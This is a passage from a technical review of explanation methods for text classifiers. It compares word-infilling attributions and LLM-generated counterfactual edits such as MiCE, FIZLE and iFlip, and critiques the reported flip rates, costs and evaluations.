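Pham and colleagues ran four tests that avoid this bias. The tests used six metrics and three datasets, though not every metric was used on every dataset. Two of the tests involve retraining. In the first, the researchers delete the top-scoring words from the training and test examples, train five new classifiers and measure their accuracy. In the second, they use BERT to replace the words instead of deleting them. Lower accuracy means that the removed words carried more information about the label.

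On film reviews, deleting the 10% of words ranked most important lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out scores and to 76.2% with input marginalization, a statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. The other five comparisons, which removed up to 30% of the words, showed no significant difference. Deleting a random 10% of words lowered accuracy only to 89.2%, so both methods find words that affect the model's predictions.

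Leave-one-out also agreed better with the words people had marked as important. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.53 against 0.52 on film reviews, 0.52 against 0.46 on sentence comparison (counting only words that three annotators had marked), and 0.23 against 0.09 on MultiRC, a reading test with long passages.

The last test replaces the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers. Since this destroys what the classifier had learned, an attribution that describes the classifier should change. On film reviews, attribution scores changed sign for 71% of words under leave-one-out and 62% under input marginalization.

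Pham and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that infilling beats deleting a single word. That seems right, although the retraining tests cover only film reviews and most of the differences are small. One result from Kim and colleagues does not depend on a replacement test. Their method, input marginalization, gave words that annotators had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for padding. But the comparison is with padding rather than plain deletion, and many neutral words are ones like *the* and *of*. Input marginalization gives these words low scores because BERT predicts them easily, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

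### Why predictable words score near zero

One of the film reviews reads "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". If a program masks *stepping*, BERT assigns the original word a probability of 0.979. The next candidate, *rolling*, gets 0.005.

Write *p* for the probability of the original word and *f̄* for the average output over all the other candidates. Then

a = f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f̄] = (1 − p) · (f(x) − f̄)

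The second bracket is the effect of changing the word, and multiplying by the first shrinks it. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on *stepping* and outputs 0.95 when the word is present and 0.05 when any other word replaces it. The effect of changing the word is 0.90, but the attribution is 0.021 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02. Using log odds doesn't help much, since the attribution is then 0.49 units, compared with 8.5 for the full change. Because outputs lie between 0 and 1, no classifier could give *stepping* an attribution above 0.021 on the probability scale.

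This explains why randomising the classifier changed so little. In another example, people are preparing hot air balloons, and BERT can predict each of *hot*, *air* and *balloons* from the other two. All three words scored near zero for both the trained classifier and three randomised versions of it.

Predictable words are common. When Pham and colleagues masked one word at a time, BERT's first choice was the original word in 49% of cases on film reviews, 59% on sentence comparison and 65% on MultiRC. When the first choice was correct, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the attribution of a typical predictable word to less than 0.2. The problem is worst in longer passages, which give BERT more context. On MultiRC, input marginalization recovered only 6% of the words that people had marked, compared with 29% for leave-one-out.

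These low scores mislead anyone who wants to know which words the classifier's output depends on. In this example the output depends only on *stepping*, but the word's score of 0.02 suggests that it has almost no effect. The score is correct if it measures the information that a word adds to its context, because *stepping* adds almost none before *stone*.

Excluding the original word and rescaling the other probabilities would remove the factor (1 − p). Pham and colleagues reject this because the other candidates are so improbable that the text becomes unnatural again, as with *a good rolling stone for director Sprecher*. They think infilling may work better on phrases. Masking *stepping stone* as a unit would remove BERT's strongest clue, and BERT would probably spread its probability over many alternatives.

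A second measure from Harbecke and Alt, the standard deviation of *f* over the candidates, is less affected by the problem. It describes how sensitive the model is to the word in that position. For the invented classifier it is √(0.979 × 0.021) × 0.90 ≈ 0.13, about seven times the attribution. It doesn't depend on which word was actually there, so it can't show whether *stepping* counted for or against the label.

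Even when the original word is hard to predict, the language model may replace it with a synonym. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of replacing *great* with *amazing*, which would probably leave the prediction unchanged, so their method, FRED, picks words of the opposite sentiment. This makes effects easier to see, but the result no longer estimates what would happen with a typical word in the gap.

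### Infilling in LIME

LIME removes about half the words in a typical sample, so fluent replacements could help it more. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill each gap with the most probable word, producing 1,000 samples per review. They used only one candidate per gap because averaging over combinations of candidates for ten gaps would take far too many queries.

This version did better on the retraining tests. The table gives accuracy on film reviews after deleting the words that each version scored highest, and lower is better:

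| Words deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

The large gap at 30% arises partly because the accuracy for ordinary LIME rose when more words were deleted. Removing more evidence should not make the task easier, so the pattern of deletions may itself have helped the new classifiers predict the label. When the test used BERT to replace the words instead of deleting them, the advantage was 4.0 points at 10% and only 0.1 at 30%.

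Agreement with human annotations did not improve. F1 was 0.568 for LIME and 0.557 with BERT, and training BERT further on film reviews made no difference. This may be because the mask no longer describes the text accurately. LIME's linear formula treats *wonderful* as absent whenever its mask value is 0, but BERT may have put *wonderful* back or inserted *great*. The output then still depends on praise that the formula counts as missing.

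### From free paraphrase to controlled infilling

A large language model can write whole sentences similar to the original instead of replacing single words. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate samples with a wider vocabulary than the original text, guided by the classifier so that the samples include every class. Ordinary LIME can only delete words from the original, so it may never produce a negative version of a positive review.

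Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes syntax, word choice and tone together. If every sample that loses *wonderful* also becomes shorter and more formal, a linear formula can't separate the three effects. Their alternative, LIME-LLM, returns to LIME's binary masks and uses the generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only to replace the masked words. Each mask produces exactly one text, and the generator must leave the unmasked words unchanged.

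The generator fills gaps in one of two ways. A neutral infill aims to keep the classifier's original label, and a boundary infill aims to change it. Applied to the example review, they might produce:

| Masked words | Type of infill | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| thin, wonderful | neutral | The plot is slight but the acting is truly superb. |
| but, wonderful | boundary | The plot is thin and the acting is truly dreadful. |

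LIME-LLM generates 20 such samples per text, ten of each type, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. For boundary infills, it preferentially masks words that already have a high attribution, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms. Without this rule, the generator tends to replace *terrible* with *poor* and leave the label unchanged. LIME-LLM then runs the classifier on the samples and fits a weighted linear formula, as LIME does. The weights combine word overlap with the similarity of sentence embeddings.

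### The LIME-LLM results

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 film-review sentences from SST-2, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. They compared the attributions with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as justifying the label. Their main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

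| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM beats Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, even though Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's gradients and LIME-LLM has no access to the classifier's internals. LIME-LLM also beats LLiMe by a wide margin, which is evidence for using controlled edits over free paraphrase. But the comparison on hateful posts is weak because LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of them, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

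Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's 0.255 on grammar to broken samples that carry no signal, but scores with no signal would give about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on hateful posts, both higher than any method in the table. LIME's scores therefore contain a good deal of information, but with the wrong sign. The cause might be the class for which the software computed the scores, or the way deletion affects these particular classifiers. Either way, the reported 135% improvement over LIME on grammar is a poor measure of what fluent text contributes.

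LIME-LLM leads Integrated Gradients by 0.016 on film reviews, but the test used only 50 sentences, and Mihaila and colleagues give no confidence interval for LIME-LLM. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the precision of the top-scoring words, Integrated Gradients scores higher on film reviews (0.483 to 0.425) and slightly higher on hateful posts.

Changing the language model that fills the masked words can also change how explanation methods rank. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM scores 0.578 on film reviews and 0.550 on hateful posts, below Integrated Gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scores 0.682 and 0.659. The classifier being explained stays the same, as it did with *film* and *movie* in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

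### Agreement with people and the risk of a built-in answer

A more basic problem is that human rationales describe how people would justify the label. If a classifier detects hateful posts by an odd cue, such as a punctuation habit, a faithful attribution will mark the punctuation and get a low ROC-AUC. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish faithfulness to the model from plausibility, meaning agreement with human explanations. They applied LIME to four sizes of the same language model, DeBERTaV3, and found that the larger versions performed better at the tasks but their explanations agreed no more with human ones. Selecting only correctly labelled texts, as Mihaila and colleagues did, makes it more likely that the classifier and the annotators used the same words, but a classifier can still reach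 the correct label from an irrelevant cue.

LIME-LLM could also score well on plausibility because its generator, when asked to make a review negative, will change the words that people consider important. Suppose all ten boundary samples replace *wonderful* and get an output of 0.1, while all ten neutral samples keep it and get 0.9. The linear formula will give *wonderful* a coefficient near 0.8. If every boundary sample also changed *but* to *and*, the linear fit could not separate the effects of the two changes. Film-review sentences average about 20 tokens, so 20 samples have to determine roughly 20 coefficients and a constant. A penalty on the coefficients selects among solutions that fit the samples equally well.

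The classifier's real outputs limit this effect. Telling the generator the target label can exaggerate an effect or assign it to the wrong words, but it can't create one if the classifier ignores every word the generator changed, because the boundary samples would not flip and the coefficients would stay small. The randomisation test that Pham and colleagues used would be a good check. If LIME-LLM still marked *wonderful* for a classifier with a random final layer, the attribution would be coming from the generator.

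Language models may have influenced the human standard too. Film reviews and CoLA had no word-level rationales, so Mihaila and colleagues collected their own. Their main text says two people labelled the test items independently, but an appendix says two people verified rationales that an LLM had written. If the appendix is right, the annotators may have accepted choices they would not have made themselves, which would favour a method built on a similar LLM.

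### What infilling costs

Scoring a 20-word sentence with leave-one-out takes 21 queries to the explained model. Input marginalization takes about 15,800 queries with 791 candidates per word, or about 200 with only the ten most probable candidates, which Pham and colleagues used. LIME-LLM makes only 20 queries to the classifier, but a large model has to write the samples first, which takes time. The 150 explanations took 58 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe took 11 hours because it called its generator 3,550 times, compared with 150 times for LIME-LLM.

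The Anchors method looks for the smallest set of words that is enough to preserve a model's prediction. It holds a candidate set fixed, replaces each of the other words with probability one half, and accepts the set if the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of samples. For a restaurant review that called the menu and the food great, the service not bad and the prices fine, it returned *great*, *not*, *bad* and *fine*. By default it replaces words with the symbol "UNK", but users can have BERT fill the gaps instead.

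In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) tried both options on 50 restaurant reviews. The BERT version took ten times as long and returned longer sets of words. These sets matched the words that the classifier's gradients ranked highest about as well as the other version's did, with an average overlap of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their later paper on FRED, they add that the infilled sentences were often still meaningless. With half the words missing, BERT has little context for guessing them.

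However, this test did not fairly assess fluency, because the classifier was a small network that received only weighted word counts. It could not detect broken grammar, and replacing a word with "UNK" was the same as removing it, so there was no out-of-distribution problem for fluent text to solve. For a classifier that does read word order, fluent text may be worth the extra effort when many words must be removed at once. Developers who control the training can use the remedy of Hase and colleagues, which takes less effort, and train the model on masked texts too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats such training as a requirement for faithful attribution.

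## Editing a text until the model's answer changes

Infilling gives every word a score, but it does not produce a text that the explained model would label differently. To produce one, a program needs a target label and a way to propose edits until the explained model assigns that label. There are too many possible edits to try them all, so the quality of the proposals matters. Early methods trained a language model to propose edits. Many recent ones prompt a general-purpose model instead, which is much easier but changes the explained model's label less reliably.

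### MiCE

Ross and colleagues built MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) around two models. The model being explained is a classifier based on RoBERTa. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill a gap with several words.

Stage 1 teaches the editor which words go with which label. For each training text, the program computes the gradient of the classifier's logit for the label with respect to each token's embedding, then scores the token by summing the absolute values of the gradient's components. It masks the highest-scoring tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text, puts the label in front, and trains T5 to restore the missing words. From the example review, T5 might receive "positive" followed by *The plot is thin but the acting is \_\_\_*, and learn to write *truly wonderful*. The label can be the correct one or, for users without labelled data, the classifier's own prediction.

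Stage 2 makes the edit:

1. Choose the target label *y′*. Ross and colleagues use the label with the second-highest probability.
2. Mask the *n*% of tokens with the highest gradient scores, where *n* lies between 0 and 55.
3. Put *y′* in front of the masked text and sample 15 fillings from the editor.
4. Run the classifier on the results. If one of them gets the label *y′*, try a smaller *n*, and otherwise a larger one. This binary search tests four values of *n*.
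5. Stop if an edit has produced *y′*. Otherwise keep the three candidates with the highest probability of *y′* and repeat from step 2 with each of them, for at most three rounds.

For the ten-word review, the binary search might start by masking 27.5% of the words, or about three. If putting "negative" in front of *The plot is thin but the \_\_\_ is \_\_\_* leads to an edit that changes the model's answer, the search next tries about 14%, or one word. Beam search, which keeps several candidates between rounds, helps when no single round of edits is enough.

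The first round produces 4 × 15 = 60 candidates and each later round 3 × 60 = 180, so one explanation can take up to 420 classifier queries. Explaining a film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

### What the editor's training contributes

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on long film reviews from IMDB and removed MiCE's components one at a time. The fluency ratio compares how well a language model predicts the edited text and the original. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

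| Version of MiCE | Flip rate | Share of words changed | Fluency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Random masking in stage 1 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.958 |
| No target label in stage 2 | 0.999 | 0.327 | 0.968 |
| No label in stage 1 | 0.997 | 0.362 | 0.967 |
| No label in either stage | 0.994 | 0.369 | 0.966 |
| No stage 1 at all | 0.995 | 0.360 | 0.960 |

Training the editor hardly changes the flip rate, because with hundreds of attempts per review, even an untrained editor nearly always finds some text that the classifier labels differently. Training does make the edits smaller. Without labels, the editor has to change twice as many words before it happens to write something negative. A flip rate near 100% may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the editor.

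Random masking in stage 1 lowers the flip rate on harder tasks. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, MiCE flipped 91.5% of answers and changed 33.1% of the words. With random masking, it flipped 79.9%.

MiCE's edits are about as small as people's. On 76 reviews where a human edit also flipped the classifier's prediction, people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%. But MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had edited, so each edit is one of several possible explanations.

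Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the classifier's answer. Undoing each change in turn and rerunning the classifier would show which ones were unnecessary, and would take one query per change.

### A shortcut in film reviews

One review praised a war film for its "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with the rating 7/10. When MiCE changed the rating to 4/10, the classifier's label changed to negative, although all the praise was still there. An attribution might have pointed to this fault but could not have demonstrated it.

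To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. They compared how often each token appeared among the removed or inserted words with how often it appeared in reviews generally. In edits towards "negative", the three most over-represented tokens among the removals were 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. In edits towards "positive", 4/10 was the most over-represented removal, and the insertions included 10, *excellent* and *amazing*. Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

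The edits support this, since each one changed the classifier's prediction. But T5 was trained on the same reviews, and it may have generated ratings so often because it had also learned that they correlate with the labels. A cleaner test would change only the rating in many reviews and measure the average effect.

### Polyjuice

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients and a separate editor for each task. TIGTEC (Bhan and colleagues, 2023) also uses importance scores to decide which tokens to edit. Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) doesn't use the classifier. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024), its developers trained GPT-2 on triples of a sentence, a control code and a changed version of the sentence. The code names the type of change, such as negation, a different quantifier or a replaced word.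 Users can also mark blanks to choose where the change goes. Given the code for negation, Polyjuice might turn *the acting is truly wonderful* into *the acting is not wonderful at all*.

Polyjuice generates variants of a sentence without using the model being explained. It would generate the same variants for a sentiment classifier and a spam filter, so a variant explains nothing about either model until a researcher runs that model on it. To find variants that change the model's answer, the researcher generates many and keeps those that get a different label.

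Without such a filter, most of Polyjuice's edits fail to change the model's answer. In McAleese and Keane's tests, only 35% flipped a BERT sentiment classifier's answer. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, report a flip rate of 97% on long film reviews, but with an average normalised edit distance of 0.88. Polyjuice had replaced almost the whole review, and a different answer on an unrelated text doesn't explain the model's answer on the original.

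### Prompted editing with FLARE and FIZLE

Large language models can follow an instruction to edit a text, so nobody has to train an editor. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, proposed a method that later papers call FLARE. It uses three prompts:

1. Tell the generator which label the classifier predicted, and ask for the "latent features" behind it, such as tone or ambiguity.
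2. Ask which words in the text are associated with those features.
3. Ask for a minimally edited version that changes only some of those words and gets a different label.

For the example review, the first answer might be *admiration for the cast*, the second *truly, wonderful*, and the third a review that ends in *truly dreadful*. With GPT-4 as the generator, FLARE changed the answer of a small BERT-type classifier on 98.0% of film reviews, 84.8% of news articles sorted by topic, and 70.4% of sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 36.7% for news and 34.1% for sentence pairs.

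The two versions of FIZLE, the method in the 2024 paper, correspond to FLARE with steps removed. The "naive" version uses a single prompt to request the edit, and the "guided" version first has the model identify the words that caused the label. On film reviews with GPT-3.5, the flip rate was 86.4% with all three FLARE steps, 78.5% without the latent features and 59.2% with a single prompt. The extra steps made almost no difference for an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, whose flip rate was 95.4% with a single prompt.

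Guidance also made the edits smaller, which often lowered the flip rate:

| GPT-4o as generator | Flip rate | Normalised edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News topics, naive | 90.1% | 0.55 |
| News topics, guided | 62.5% | 0.19 |
| Sentence pairs, naive | 79.4% | 0.16 |
| Sentence pairs, guided | 66.6% | 0.09 |

In the guided version, the generator lists causes before it edits the text. This list is a guess rather than an explanation, because the generator is given only the text and its label. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B produced such lists for news articles, 64.5% of them contained at least one word that did not appear in the article.

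### Five methods compared

McAleese and Keane used five methods to explain BERT classifiers on 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 question-sentence pairs from QNLI. For each QNLI pair, the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer to the question. One of the methods, FIZLE, used GPT-4 Turbo.

The other two methods have access to the classifier's gradients. HotFlip, an adversarial method, can substitute any word in the vocabulary. CLOSS uses BERT to generate plausible words for each position, then searches for a combination that changes the classifier's answer. Similarity here is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower values mean more natural text.

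| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

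The prompted edits read better than those of HotFlip and CLOSS on both datasets. They flip the sentiment classifier's prediction most of the time, but they usually fail on QNLI. CLOSS flips nearly every QNLI prediction while changing very little of the text.

McAleese and Keane conclude that on some datasets, a method needs gradients to find the tokens that matter. That seems right for flipping the model's answer. However, all their measures are automatic, so the results don't show whether readers would agree that CLOSS's edited sentences no longer answer the question. Many might disagree, because 95% of the text is unchanged.

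### Why good edits leave the classifier unmoved

Here *h(c)* is the label a reader would give the edited text. A prompt such as "make this review negative" specifies *h(c) = y′*, but validity requires *f(c) = y′*. Training on human writing teaches the generator what a negative review looks like but gives it no information about this classifier's decision boundary. The two conditions coincide only if the classifier agrees with readers on the edited text. Kaushik and colleagues showed with hand-edited reviews that high accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee this agreement.

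The generator could also be bad at the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this is the case for sentence pairs, because language models struggle with reasoning. Their figures partly support this. With a single prompt, the flip rate on SNLI rose from 56.4% with GPT-3.5 to 78.0% with GPT-4, but it was about the same with GPT-4o, at 79.4%. Today's models are stronger, but better editing skill doesn't give a generator information about how an unfamiliar classifier behaves.

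How often edits change a model's answer depends partly on the classifier. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, used Llama 3.3 70B to write FIZLE edits for SNLI. When the generator edited the premise, 40.2% of the edits flipped a BERT classifier's answer, but 75.9% flipped the answer of one based on RoBERTa. For edits to the hypothesis, the figures were 53.4% and 82.1%. Both classifiers were run on the same texts, so poor editing can't explain the gap.

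One of their examples shows such a disagreement. The premise describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis is that she is outside. The generator had to produce a contradiction, so it moved her indoors. Any reader would accept this as a contradiction, but BERT labelled it "neutral". A later attempt also put her indoors, and BERT labelled it "entailment".

The usual tests of these methods leave out the classifier's mistakes, which are mostly what someone debugging it wants explained. FLARE and FIZLE, for example, were evaluated only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, where its label already matches the reader's.

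### Letting the classifier choose

The obvious remedy is to give the generator information about the classifier. *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Classifier-guided generation (CGG) ranks words using the classifier's gradients and lists the top 25% in the prompt. Classifier-guided validation (CGV) has the generator write several candidates (5 for a film review, 10 for an SNLI pair), runs the classifier on each, and returns the valid candidate closest to the original.

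With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, the results were:

| Method | Reviews, flip rate | Reviews, tokens changed | SNLI, flip rate | SNLI, tokens changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 0.93 | 46.2 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| CGG (word hints) | 0.94 | 45.4 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| CGV (candidates checked) | 0.99 | 34.6 | 0.84 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.00 | 32.7 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
| MiCE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 0.85 | 5.6 |

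Checking candidates changes the model's answer nearly as often as MiCE does, with smaller edits, no training and at most ten queries. The word hints are much less useful, and on SNLI they make the results worse. The generators did follow the hints. On SNLI, they changed between 70% and 75% of the listed words, up from at most 40%. But they often replaced a word with a synonym, such as *try* with *consider*. A word that supports the current label may also be the wrong place to introduce evidence for another label. For instance, the generator may have to add something new to make a hypothesis contradict its premise.

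Generating more candidates helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With a 0.45 chance of success per attempt on SNLI, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.55¹⁰ = 99.7% of the time. The actual figure is 84%, so the generator must fail repeatedly in the same way on some pairs.

### A classifier with reversed labels

An accurate classifier agrees with readers most of the time, so a generator can get high flip rates by changing how a reader would label the text, without learning anything about the classifier. To test whether a generator does learn about the classifier, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple one on film reviews with the labels swapped. It labels only 17% of ordinary test reviews correctly, and making it return "positive" usually requires a harsher review. The generator could in principle work this out, because the prompt contained an example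 labelled the classifier's way.

The edits flipped the reversed classifier's answer less often than the accurate classifier's. With word hints, Llama 3.1's flip rate was 28% on the reversed classifier and 94% on the accurate one, while GPT-4o-mini's rates were 38% and 97%. With candidate checking, Llama 3.1 reached 76% on the reversed classifier and GPT-4o-mini 79%, compared with 99% for both on the accurate one. The accurate classifier was a BERT model and the reversed one was a logistic regression, but that can hardly explain differences this large.

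Five independent attempts that each succeed a quarter of the time would give 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%, so the 76% does not mean that checking taught the generator how the classifier works. The generator kept producing edits suited to human readers, and the check selected the occasional one that happened to change the classifier's answer. That edit is still a valid counterfactual, but the generator's explanation of why it worked should not be trusted.

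### FitCF

FitCF gives the generator examples of successful counterfactuals. To make them, it groups the dataset's texts by sentence-embedding similarity and takes typical texts from each group. It finds the most important words in each text with an attribution method such as LIME and asks an LLM for a counterfactual. A BERT classifier then checks the results. If a counterfactual changes the classifier's prediction, it and the original text become an example in the prompt, which contains ten examples for news topics and eight for film-review sentences. For each new text, the generator receives these examples and the new text's most important words.

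With Qwen2.5 72B, LIME attributions and news articles, FitCF raised the flip rate to 45.0%, from 21.5% for FIZLE. The number of examples mattered most, since halving it cut the rate to 18.0%. Leaving out the important words cut the rate to 40.7%, and skipping the check cut it to 42.5%. With Llama 3 8B, FitCF raised the flip rate only from 93.5% to 95.5%, but it edited much less, changing 19% of the text's length compared with 61% for FIZLE.

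In the FitCF experiments, Wang and colleagues used BERT to find the important words and check the examples, but the LLM that wrote the final edits also judged whether they had changed the label. These flip rates therefore do not measure how often the edits change BERT's prediction. The 45.0% is how often Qwen assigned its own edited articles to a new topic. Llama 3 8B, the smallest generator, did best in these tests, but it may write better edits or may just be more likely to label a topic as changed. The experiment is incomplete as evidence about explaining BERT until someone runs BERT on the final edits.

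### iFlip and its feedback loop

A person whose edit fails would look at the result and try again. iFlip, the method that Wang, Wang and Feldhus propose, automates this. The generator writes a first candidate x̃₀, and the classifier labels it. If the label is the target, the process ends. Otherwise the generator receives the original text, the failed candidate and some feedback *fₖ*, and writes the next one:

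x̃ₖ = G(x, x̃ₖ₋₁, y, y′, fₖ)

This can happen up to five times. The feedback is either the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that an attribution method ranks highest, or a written critique. The generator writes the critique itself, so the critique, unlike the other two kinds of feedback, contains no new measurement of the classifier.

The following SNLI example uses word lists as feedback. The premise is "Man in robe making designs on dirt ground", the classifier's original label is "neutral", and the target label is "contradiction". Wang and colleagues let the run continue after it had succeeded.

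| Attempt | Hypothesis | Classifier's label | Word edits ÷ 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A man making designs in the dirt outside. | neutral | 0 |
| 1 | A man making designs in the dirt outdoors. | neutral | 0.125 |
| 2 | A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors. | contradiction | 0.875 |
| 3 | The same, with another man making designs in the dirt outside | neutral | above 1 |

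The first attempt swaps one word for a synonym, which changes neither the classifier's label nor the meaning for a reader. After the first round of feedback, the generator replaces everything except *A man*, and the label flips. After the second round, the generator adds the original scene back in, and the label returns to neutral. iFlip would have stopped after attempt 2.

That result is valid but far from minimal. For most readers, replacing *man* with *woman* would be enough to contradict the premise. iFlip stops at the first flip and has no step for shrinking the edit, so it doesn't search for a smaller one. The explanation is also vague, because *indoors*, *carpet*, *cleaning* or all of them could have changed the classifier's prediction.

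With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, iFlip using written critiques flipped more labels than FIZLE on film reviews (99.6% against 92.4%), news articles (90.0% against 41.6%), edited premises (56.6% against 40.2%) and edited hypotheses (68.0% against 53.4%). These rates count any change of label, including a change to the wrong one of three labels. On news, the embeddings of the original and edited texts were less similar with iFlip (0.53) than with FIZLE (0.71).

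### How much the feedback helps

iFlip adds two things to a single prompt: more attempts, each checked by the classifier, and advice between attempts. To separate them, Wang and colleagues also ran iFlip with no feedback and with a list of randomly chosen words. These are the flip rates for OLMo 2 7B, a small open model:

| Feedback | Film reviews | News | SNLI premise | SNLI hypothesis | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
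| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 | 0.75 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.80 |
| Important words (SHAP) | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 | 0.78 |
| Written critique | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.770 | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.964 | 0.784 | 0.660 | 0.826 | 0.81 |

SHAP is one of four attribution methods in the study, and on average, pointing to random words worked better than all four. Most of the gain must come from trying again and checking the result. On SNLI premises, fewer than 30% of first attempts succeeded, and repeating the attempt without feedback raised this to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues call pointing to highly attributed words essential to their method, but this table does not support that claim.

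The printed prompts may be part of the reason. Those for confidence and word lists state that the text already has the desired label and ask for a smaller edit, but this step runs only when the label is still wrong. If the experiments used these prompts, they misled the generator, and feedback might help more with better prompts.

Stronger generators may also benefit more from critiques. With Qwen3 32B, the flip rate on SNLI hypotheses was 75.4% with critiques and 56.2% with confidence feedback. Wang and colleagues report no run of this model without feedback, so the benefit over plain repetition is unknown.

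Stopping at the first flip makes a much clearer difference. When OLMo kept revising with confidence feedback, the final flip rate fell from 78.4% to 50.7% on news and from 66.0% to 34.0% on SNLI premises, because later revisions undid earlier flips. Saving every valid candidate and returning the closest one, as CGV does, would avoid this loss and might also produce smaller edits.

### Query costs

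The table gives the largest number of calls needed for one text, excluding the query for the original label and the computation of attributions.

| Method | Information from the classifier | Generator calls | Classifier queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiCE | gradients and probabilities | 420 | 420 |
| FLARE | original label | 3 | 1, to check the result |
| FIZLE | original label | 1 or 2 | 1, to check the result |
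| CGV | labels of the candidates | 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 |
| iFlip with confidence | label and probability | 6 | 6 |
| iFlip with critiques | labels | 11 | 6 |

MiCE calls small models that a researcher can run locally, while a prompted generator may be a large commercial model. iFlip rarely needs its maximum number of rounds. With Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 0.01 extra rounds on film reviews and 0.80 on news, but 2.75 on SNLI premises. Critiques add much more time. OLMo took 17.9 hours on the news articles with critiques and 7.3 with confidence feedback. Given the small difference in flip rates, repeated attempts with a simple check look like the better default.

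### The drift towards adversarial edits

A search that rewards flips and small distances does not measure whether the meaning has changed, so it will exploit a quirk of the classifier if that produces a flip with the smallest edit. Such edits seem to be common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' FIZLE experiments included BAE, an adversarial attack that swaps words for suggestions from BERT. BAE flipped the classifier's label on 79.6% of film reviews, with an average edit distance of 0.04. GPT-4 flipped 99.6% with a single prompt, at a distance of 0.23. Pushing a generator towards ever smaller edits would make it more like BAE.

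A fluent generator avoids gibberish but can still produce edits that exploit the model's quirks. For example, changing a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 is perfect English but leaves the rest of a glowing review unchanged.

Running a second classifier on the successful edits can help detect this drift. An edit that changes the meaning should flip both classifiers, while one that exploits a quirk of the first will often fail on the second. When Wang and colleagues ran a RoBERTa classifier on the edits OLMo had made with confidence feedback for a BERT news classifier, the flip rate fell from 78.4% to 55.2%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell only from 89.0% to 80.4%. A stronger generator apparently relies less on edits that happen to flip only the first classifier.

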